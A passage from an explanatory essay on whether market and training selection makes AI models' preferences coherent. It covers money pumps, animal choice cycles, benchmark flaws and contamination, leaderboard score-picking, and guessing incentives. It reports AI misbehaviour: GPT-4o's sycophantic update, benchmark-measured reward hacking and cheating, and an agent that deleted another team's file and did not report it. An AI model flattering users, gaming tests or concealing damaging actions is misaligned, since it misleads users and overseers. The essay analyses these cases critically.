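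The model with two exchange rates would get the same protection if it traded at market prices. Suppose many traders buy and sell engineers' hours and the price settles at 15 credits. The model's rate while coding is 10 credits an hour, so it sells its hour for 15. Its rate while advising is 24, so it buys an hour back for 15. It finishes with one hour and 30 credits, as it began. The company lost 12 credits only because no market made the prices in the model's two roles equal.

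This protection weakens the case for selection. If inconsistent traders lose nothing, competition won't drive them out, and the first version of the economists' argument fails. The second fails too, because, as Laibson and Yariv point out, the absence of money pumps doesn't distinguish ordinary preferences from strange ones. Inconsistent consumers still behave differently in ways that a suitable test of their purchases could reveal, but bankruptcy won't separate them from consistent consumers.

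*Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, finds that money pumps become plausible when trading has a cost, but only for people who mispredict their own behavior. A model that cannot see its other sessions may well mispredict its own. With a fee of half a credit per trade, it would lose one credit, far less than 12, every time it sold an hour and bought it back. The loss depends on the fee, not on the gap between the two exchange rates.

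Competition also fails to prevent some losses that leave an inconsistent agent worse off by its own standards without reducing its total holdings. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer with the same shifting preferences, who this time foresees her own change of mind, starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and trades her way to 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units, but by the standards she holds on each day, she would have been better off if the market had been closed.

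Hidden prices survive competition too. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers are naive and run up $60 each in fees they didn't expect. Competing banks can break even by charging $70 for the account. Naive customers then pay $130, while the others avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort, for a total cost of $80. A rival that offers a $100 account with no hidden fees and explains how the other accounts work gains no customers, because anyone who understands the explanation prefers the existing account at $80. Laibson calls this the curse of education. Nobody has an incentive to tell the naive customers about the fees, so they keep paying them.

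Some buyers are exploitable because of how they gather information. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who ask one previous buyer about a lottery and buy it if that person's experience was good. Suppose the lottery pays $1 with a 90% chance and costs its holder $20 otherwise. It loses $1.10 on average, but nine out of ten people who ask will buy it. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Their result is compatible with Laibson and Yariv's theorem because these buyers misjudge what they are buying, whereas Naif knows what she is buying but changes her mind about how much she wants it.

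### Cycles that help an animal survive

Even if selection did penalize every loss, it would not necessarily remove intransitive choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal can maximize its fitness and still choose in a cycle. Options the animal doesn't take now may still be available later, for instance as insurance against a run of bad luck, so they affect what it can expect from the future.

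An invented example shows how this can happen. A bird needs 3 units of food over two days to survive, and can visit one patch a day. Patch A has an 80% chance of yielding 2 units and otherwise yields nothing. Patch B has a 30% chance of yielding 3 units and otherwise yields nothing. Patch C has a 90% chance of yielding 1 unit and a 10% chance of yielding 2. Two of the three patches are within reach, and the same two will be there tomorrow.

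| Patches within reach | Survival if it visits the first today | Survival if it visits the second today | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 51% | A |
| B and C | 51% | 37% | B |
| C and A | 82% | 80% | C |

In the last row, a bird that visits C first has a 10% chance of finding 2 units, after which a second visit to C is certain to provide enough. If it finds only 1 unit, it can try A the next day, so its total chance of survival is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If it starts with A and finds nothing, neither patch can save it, so its chance is 0.80. C is the better first choice because the bird can still fall back on A. B is a worse fallback, so when C is paired with B, the bird should start with B.

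A later result does not depend on changes in the animal's reserves. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes work by John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston on animals that maximize their long-run rate of energy gain. The result assumes that the options available now are a guide to those available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others. The best choices can then form a cycle. The university compares the animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. The better purchase between house A and house B may depend on whether house C is also for sale, because each takes a different time to finish.

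These animals are consistent in that they rank whole plans by their chance of survival. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* replies to the later result by arguing that the available options carry information, so behavior that seems to violate the axioms may still maximize utility. The diner who took frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen is one example. The same reasoning applies to the bird, because eating at C today with A available tomorrow is a different two-day plan from eating at C today with B available tomorrow.

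Selection for one measure of success can therefore produce an agent that looks intransitive to anyone who records only the pair on offer and the first choice. An AI model working through a long task might choose in a cycle for such a reason, and a tester would have to rule that out before calling the model incoherent. The explanation is less plausible for a survey question whose answer has no later consequences.

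Some cycles in animals seem to have no such justification. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the first of three odors to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. The researchers traced such behavior to how single sensory neurons respond. The cycle did not come from pooling worms with different preferences. However, they had to search for a combination of doses that produced the cycle reliably, so it may seldom have harmed worms in nature.

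Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, argue that several decision rules may do well in the environment where they evolved, so selection there cannot favor one over another. Some of those rules may then do very badly in a new environment, such as a laboratory. They illustrate this with a debate about whether animals maximize their gains or follow the matching law (roughly, that animals divide their responses among options in proportion to the rewards each has brought).

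### Copies that share one risk

Matching can be the best policy when selection acts on many copies at once. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a population of copies of one AI agent, which they call a lineage. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing its task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant that a user has asked to share a document could send it or withhold it. The environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

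If a share q of the copies takes the task action, the lineage's size changes by a factor of mq in a task generation and m(1 − q) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth per generation, measured in logarithms, is therefore

ln m + 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The first term is the same for every lineage, so the table leaves it out. The last column compares each lineage with the one at q = 0.8 after ten generations, eight of which reward the task.

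| Share taking the task action (q) | Log growth, without ln m | One copy's chance of reward | Relative size after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 50% | 15% |
| 0.8 | −0.500 | 68% | 100% |
| 0.95 | −0.640 | 77% | 25% |
| 1 | −∞ | 80% | 0 |

Growth is highest where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage divides its copies in the same proportions as rewards are divided in the environment, just as Ann did best by staking 80% of her money on rain. A copy in that lineage succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A copy that always took the task action would succeed 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out in the first conduct generation, which arrives after five generations on average.

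The all-task lineage stays ahead until the first conduct generation. A three-generation trial has a 51% chance of containing no conduct generation, and anyone who judged the lineages by such a trial would pick the one that is certain to die out eventually. The lineage at 0.95 has a milder form of the same problem. It gains about 19% on the lineage at 0.8 in every task generation, but one conduct generation cuts its size relative to that lineage by three quarters, and it needs about eight task generations to recover.

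The result depends on shared risk. If each copy faced an independent draw, bad luck would average out across the lineage, and always taking the task action would be best. Brennan and colleagues calculate that when the copies share a draw in only half the generations, the best share for the task action is about 0.88. They note that a customer's judgment of one instance is an independent risk. A new law or a scandal that affects every copy of a model is closer to a shared risk.

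The result depends just as much on all-or-nothing survival. If copies that took the unrewarded action left at least a quarter as many offspring as the rewarded copies, a lineage would do best by always taking the task action. Developers rarely delete every instance that gives a wrong answer, so the exact 80–20 split is a poor prediction about real systems. The model also assumes that the draws are independent across generations and that the lineage is large enough for q to be an exact share. Under those conditions, the policy that selection favors can differ from the policy that gives each individual copy its best chance.

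If a tester asked many copies from the best lineage the same question, a fifth would disagree with the rest. This disagreement protects the lineage, which, like the bird, maximizes one quantity, in this case its long-run growth. The tester might still call the agent inconsistent.

The model becomes more relevant to global coherence when the agent faces several kinds of situation. The lineage's overall growth is then the average of its growth in each situation, weighted by how often that situation arises. The best policy matches the rewards in each situation separately, and its trade-off in one does not constrain its trade-off in another. If coding graders and managers want different things, the best lineage will match what each group rewards.

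Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that scores the task and the rule of conduct, combines the scores using the same weights in every situation, and turns the result into a probability of taking each action. Of their three types of agent, this one comes closest to having a single exchange rate. As the value of completing the task rises, it takes the task action almost every time, even in situations where people never reward that action. An agent that keeps a separate tally of past rewards for each situation does better in the long run, because its choices converge on the growth-maximizing shares.

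This counts against a simple kind of global coherence, in which two fixed weights settle every conflict. A more complicated utility function could assign different values in different situations and rank the right action highest in each. But it would then duplicate the separate tallies, and it would predict little about the agent's behavior in new situations.

Selection in the model is also weak in rare situations, so even a large mismatch there can last a long time. In a situation with the 80–20 rewards, a lineage that splits its copies evenly loses 0.193 in log growth. If that situation arises in one generation in 100, the average loss is 0.0019 per generation, and after 100 generations the lineage is still about 82% as large as one that makes no mistake.

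### Paying for the measured task

In all these models, an unrewarded trait is at worst unaffected, but rewarding one activity can also damage another. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), where an agent divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Brennan and colleagues cite the result to show that an agent can optimize its objective successfully and still behave in ways its designer did not intend.

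In a simplified version of the model, the agent puts effort e₁ into a measured task and e₂ into an unmeasured one, and chooses both to maximize

(v + b)e₁ + v·e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − k·e₁e₂.

Here v is what the agent gets from a unit of effort on either task without any bonus, and b is the bonus per unit on the measured task. The number k is positive if work on one task makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. With v = 6, the agent's best choices are as follows.

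| Interaction between the tasks | Effort without a bonus (measured, unmeasured) | Effort with a bonus of 3 (measured, unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other harder (k = 0.5) | 4, 4 | 8, 2 |
| None (k = 0) | 6, 6 | 9, 6 |
| Each makes the other easier (k = −0.5) | 12, 12 | 16, 14 |

In the first row, the bonus of 3 doubles effort on the measured task and halves effort on the unmeasured one. A bonus of 6 would reduce effort on the unmeasured task to zero. In the last row, a bonus of 3 raises effort on both tasks.

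In the AI case, the agent is a developer, the measured task is raising benchmark scores, and the unmeasured task is making the system consistent across contexts. The first row applies if the two tasks compete for the same engineers and computing time, because running the same choices through several contexts takes work that could have gone into raising a score. The last row applies if competence brings consistency without extra work, or if consistency helps to produce competence.

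Competition may affect local coherence (consistency within a task) and global coherence (consistency across roles) differently. A coding agent that keeps undoing its own work gets poor grades, so local coherence should increase as coding improves. The benefit of global coherence is less clear, except on long projects that combine different roles and receive a single grade.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the incentive on the measured task when the unmeasured one matters enough. An employer can do that, but a single buyer in a competitive market for AI systems cannot, because developers will keep competing on published scores for the other buyers' business.

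A developer may care about consistency for its own sake, but a training run that scores only task success is closer to the case where v = 0, because it does not directly reward effort on the unmeasured task. The model then predicts no effort on that task if k is zero or positive, but if k is −0.5, a bonus of 3 produces 4 units of effort on the measured task and 2 on the other. Such training would make a system globally coherent only as a by-product of competence. This requires a negative k, and Holmström and Milgrom's theory takes the sign of k as given.

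## What benchmarks and user ratings reward in practice

In Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, the employer knows which task the bonus pays for. But AI developers have sometimes learned only after a release, or after years of quoting a score, that they were rewarding something other than what they wanted.

### How a coding benchmark wore out

In SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, a model is given a bug report from a public software project and has to fix the code. The fix counts if certain failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The model isn't shown these tests. They come from the fix the project's programmers wrote, so they sometimes check for details the bug report doesn't mention. One task required a warning whose exact wording the programmers had settled in a discussion the model had no access to.

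OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI built the new benchmark from 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI also warned that large models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the code was public.

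SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting them and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. Other tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

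Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, so the leading model could gain less than three points by programming better and more by using memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's later history. OpenAI also tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates.

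OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then retracted the recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. By the lower count, 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and criticized them for testing whether a model could guess what a project's maintainers wanted.

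The day after the retraction on July 8, 2026, Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) pointed out that buyers had been comparing products by these scores all year.

These audits show that the scores had become a worse measure of the ability they were supposed to track. They are weaker evidence that anyone selected models for that change. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, describes the common accusation that labs train for benchmark success at odds with what users care about. But a model trained on public code can also learn the answers without anyone intending it, and OpenAI's audits do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, anyone who chose a model by its SWE-bench Verified score chose it partly for its memory of 12 Python projects. Remembering an old bug fix has no obvious connection to how the model would trade an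 hour of an engineer's time against computing credits.

### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can also get a better score by privately testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

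Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each one's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. A second, independent test of the winner would remove this bias. If the variants do differ, picking the highest-rated one also brings a real improvement, but only in whatever makes people vote for an answer.

Developers now also have wide discretion over the benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that the main comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight results on benchmarks of their choice. Picking the most flattering of several benchmarks makes a model look better than it is, much like picking the variant that happened to score highest.

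Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared the usual benchmark format obsolete: text-only questions with easily graded answers that human experts can work out in a few hours. On GPQA, a long-standing set of graduate-level science questions, models now score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, makes selective reporting harder. It covers 17 safety benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private and publishes every result. A developer can still choose which variant to release but can't withhold any of Gray Swan's results from the public.

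### Whether benchmarks can be repaired

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* reported that he thinks they are fundamentally broken but that researchers can fix them.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, starts from a puzzle. For years, researchers tuned image-recognition models against the same public test sets, which statisticians would have advised against. A model's accuracy on one dataset didn't carry over to another, but the rankings of the models did. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but differed from it as much as possible in everything else. When they trained the main models of the period on ImageNot from scratch, the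 models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

A ranking is enough for a developer who only has to pick the better of two candidates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* suggests that people who defend benchmarks are often defending their use as a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, while critics object to their use as a certificate that a model has reached some level.

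Even the rankings of language models have become unreliable. Each model has trained on different data, so a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt's remedy is to train all the models on the same practice data for a benchmark before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two benchmarks by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released, so two benchmarks disagreed about roughly one pair in four. After the shared training, the average was 0.76, and they disagreed about one pair in eight.

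This fix has limits. The largest of the 61 models had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the method works only on models that allow further training. It also measures what a model could do after that training, while many buyers use models without it. Another proposal is to keep adding harder questions as models improve, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

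Hardt also sees a problem in combining many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a developer ranks models A and B by their average position on three tasks. A comes first on two tasks and B on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join the ranking, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average position falls to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. A developer that chooses this way has no stable trade-off between tasks, like the board of directors that votes in a cycle, so it can hardly select for a stable trade-off in its models.

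Better benchmarks would make selection for ability more accurate. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores once all the models had received the same preparation, which suggests that a model with more potential on one task usually has more on the others. But nearly all the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests with correct answers. A choice between an hour and 15 credits has no correct answer until somebody decides what an hour is worth, so even a flawless benchmark of this kind would not test such choices.

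### An update that users liked

User ratings cover questions without correct answers, and in April 2025 they helped produce a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew within days. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

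OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

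A small invented example shows how harmless changes can combine like this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight λ and the primary signal has weight 1 − λ, the honest answer gets the higher total only when

0.2(1 − λ) > 0.3λ,

which means that λ must be below 0.4. Starting from zero, a change that raises the weight by 0.25 leaves the honest answer ahead, and so does a second change of the same size if the developer tests it separately. With both changes, the weight is 0.5, and training favors flattery.

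OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the new version. It did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model on the strength of the users' response. This second stage of selection was unlikely to catch the mistake made in the first, because both relied on users' approval. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

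This is one of the clearest cases of selection on a measure, because OpenAI described both the reward and the release decision. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI also recognized that its measure was bad and changed it, adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block launches over behavior problems even when user tests looked good. But a person can see flattery in a single conversation, which makes it easier to notice than a mismatch between two roles.

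Sycophancy does not imply inconsistent preferences. A model that always preferred the answer the user would like best would rank its answers consistently, although the ranking would be bad.

Later figures from Anthropic show that the amount of flattery can depend heavily on the subject. Willison's *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"* quotes a 2026 analysis in which an automatic classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Selection by approval could produce this pattern if people reward agreement more on some subjects than on others. But people may also push harder for agreement about relationships and spirituality, in which case a model with the same disposition on every subject would still flatter them more often on these two.

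### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a benchmark with sound questions and correct answers can reward unwanted behavior through its grading rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

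Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score from guessing is

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, it should be more than 75% sure.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses, and the other admits when it doesn't know.

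| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that always guesses (68 right, 32 wrong) | Model that abstains (60 right, none wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 1/4 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 36 | 60 |

Right-or-wrong grading makes the model that guesses appear more knowledgeable, although both models have learned the same facts. A developer that keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that makes 32 false statements.

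In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues trace many false statements to statistical errors in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that later training doesn't remove these falsehoods because of how models are graded. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that test-writers penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. For example, if a question tells the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, a wrong answer would lose 3 points.

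Guessing isn't evidence that a model's preferences are inconsistent. A model that guesses when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstains when the penalty is high is maximizing its expected score under both rules, so it behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is its score. A model that kept guessing under a heavy penalty would lose points, but its preferences might still be consistent. It could be maximizing something other than the score, or it could be overconfident, which is a fault in its beliefs rather than its preferences.

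In fall 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported how often models guessed on the questions they failed to answer correctly in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Share guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
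| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not stated | 4% |

All three developers compete for many of the same customers and report scores on many of the same benchmarks. Google's models rarely guess, even though the pressure of right-or-wrong grading, by itself, should lead all four models to guess nearly every time. A developer can evidently resist that pressure or select for something else as well. The figures don't show why the companies differ. A high rate may also come partly from overconfidence, since a model with high confidence in a false answer has no reason to abstain.

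### Passing without doing the task

An agent working on a computer may find the expected answer in a file, change the program that grades it, or reach the goal in a way that causes damage elsewhere. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, as the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

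That agent succeeded by a simple measure of free space. The tracker shows that models differ greatly in how often they do such things. The rates below come from Gray Swan's own pages and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tests.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
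| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between the best models from OpenAI and Google. As with guessing, competition has not made every model behave the same way.

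A low rate in these scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as going outside the scope of the test or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated without being prompted to, including leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behavior wrong less than half the time. The institute regards its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to find cheating can miss cases.

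Benchmarks normally count a pass obtained by cheating as much as any other. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the honest rate. A buyer who compared pass rates would therefore have rewarded cheating along with skill. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under a warning than without one.

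The acceptance standard given to models may also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. In the first round, before any agent had seen another's work, 33% cheated.

These experiments show that cheating often raises a model's score on the usual measure, and that some models cheat when it does. They don't prove that selection caused the cheating, because none of them followed a model through training. Gray Swan now publishes the cheating rates, so honesty on such tasks has become another kind of measured performance that buyers can use to choose models. Developers may then reduce cheating more in the scenarios Gray Swan tests than in others, which would repeat the problem that ended SWE-bench Verified.

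Cheating rates, like average task success rates, also don't show whether an agent's preferences are consistent. A cheating rate of 8% could come from an agent that cheats unpredictably in every scenario or from one that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. The second agent might weigh the same advantages and drawbacks in every scenario and find cheating worthwhile only in those two.

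GPT-6.2 Astra cheats the least of all the models in Gray Swan's tests but guesses the most of the four models in Artificial Analysis's table. Claude Opus 5.5 also guesses often and rarely cheats. Perhaps separate graders shaped the two habits, with one penalizing broken rules and the other never penalizing wrong answers. But a single preference ranking could also produce both habits, if it gives a lot of weight to following rules and very little to avoiding falsehoods. Testers could distinguish these explanations by varying the stakes in several contexts and checking whether the model trades one off against the other consistently.

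## Market niches, long tasks and the demand for consistency

Different graders can shape different habits in AI systems most freely if the AI market is divided into niches, each with its own tasks, users and standards of success. Usage records suggest that the market is partly divided in this way.

### Who uses which model for what

OpenRouter sends software developers' requests to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of its traffic. They never saw the text, but OpenRouter had used a classifier to sort about 0.25% of the requests by subject.

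Programming and technology accounted for more than 80% of the tokens that went through Anthropic's Claude models. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the tokens for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Google's models had a more even mix, including translation, science and law.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found similar concentration among Chinese model families, but cautions that such figures only describe what a model's users do with it, not which model people prefer for a given task. A popular task will also take up much of almost any model's traffic. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put programming at nearly 50% of OpenRouter's recent tokens and technology at about 15%. A model with an average mix would therefore have about 65% of its tokens in those two categories,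 so Claude, at 80%, is less specialized than it looks. DeepSeek is much further from the average, since roleplay accounts for only about 15% of all tokens.

The mix of tasks that a developer's models are used for can also change quickly. Science fell from more than half of the tokens on OpenAI's models early in 2025 to less than 15% by the end of the year, presumably because of changes in the customers more than in the models.

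The models buyers choose for each task are better evidence of niches. Demirer and colleagues matched usage to an index of benchmark scores and found that the average token in programming came from a model scoring 0.51, compared with 0.32 in translation. The best available model scored above 0.7. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimization and $0.17 for translation. Many buyers evidently won't pay whatever the highest score costs, and how much a better score is worth to them depends on the task. But customers paid only $0.16 for legal work, where mistakes are expensive, so the figures may partly reflect which applications happen to use OpenRouter.

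No model led in all twelve categories that Demirer and colleagues examined. They measured concentration by the sum of squared market shares, in percent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. If two companies each had a monopoly in one of two equal niches, the measure would be 10,000 in each niche but 5,000 in the whole market. The real market showed a weaker version of this pattern, with less concentration overall than in its categories. Translation came close to 8,000, and programming, health and marketing fell between 3,000 and 5,000.

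New models also take fewer customers from rivals than one might expect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. Economists discussed this as a general pattern at a workshop described in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*. Much of the selection in this market may therefore be between successive models from one developer, which the same customers judge on the same work.

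No developer holds a niche permanently. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead in programming from Anthropic in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models that December had existed in February. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models handled more than half of OpenRouter's usage by mid-2026, compared with an average of about 13% over the year to November 2025. Despite this turnover, the leading model still depends on the task. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again found no model dominant across uses in their 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, but judged it bad at software engineering.

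### One general model or several specialists

A market can have niches even if every model in it is consistent. A specialized model that works in only one niche cannot be inconsistent across niches. If such models took over most niches, the question of global coherence would apply to few systems.

General models have so far been hard to displace. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compared Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, with 19 general models. Jev could replace them on some narrow decisions, but it came last, 17.7 percentage points below the median of the leading models, on a test of mathematical word problems, which can require a lot of calculation even when the options are fixed.

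Most leading models are general ones that developers sell for every purpose, even if customers use them more for some purposes than others. Such a model can be inconsistent across niches, but a customer can notice this only by using it in at least two of them.

Surveys suggest that customers divide their work among several AI systems. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 100 large companies, the share using three or more families of models rose from 68% in May 2025 to 81% in January 2026. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, more than four in five respondents used at least two.

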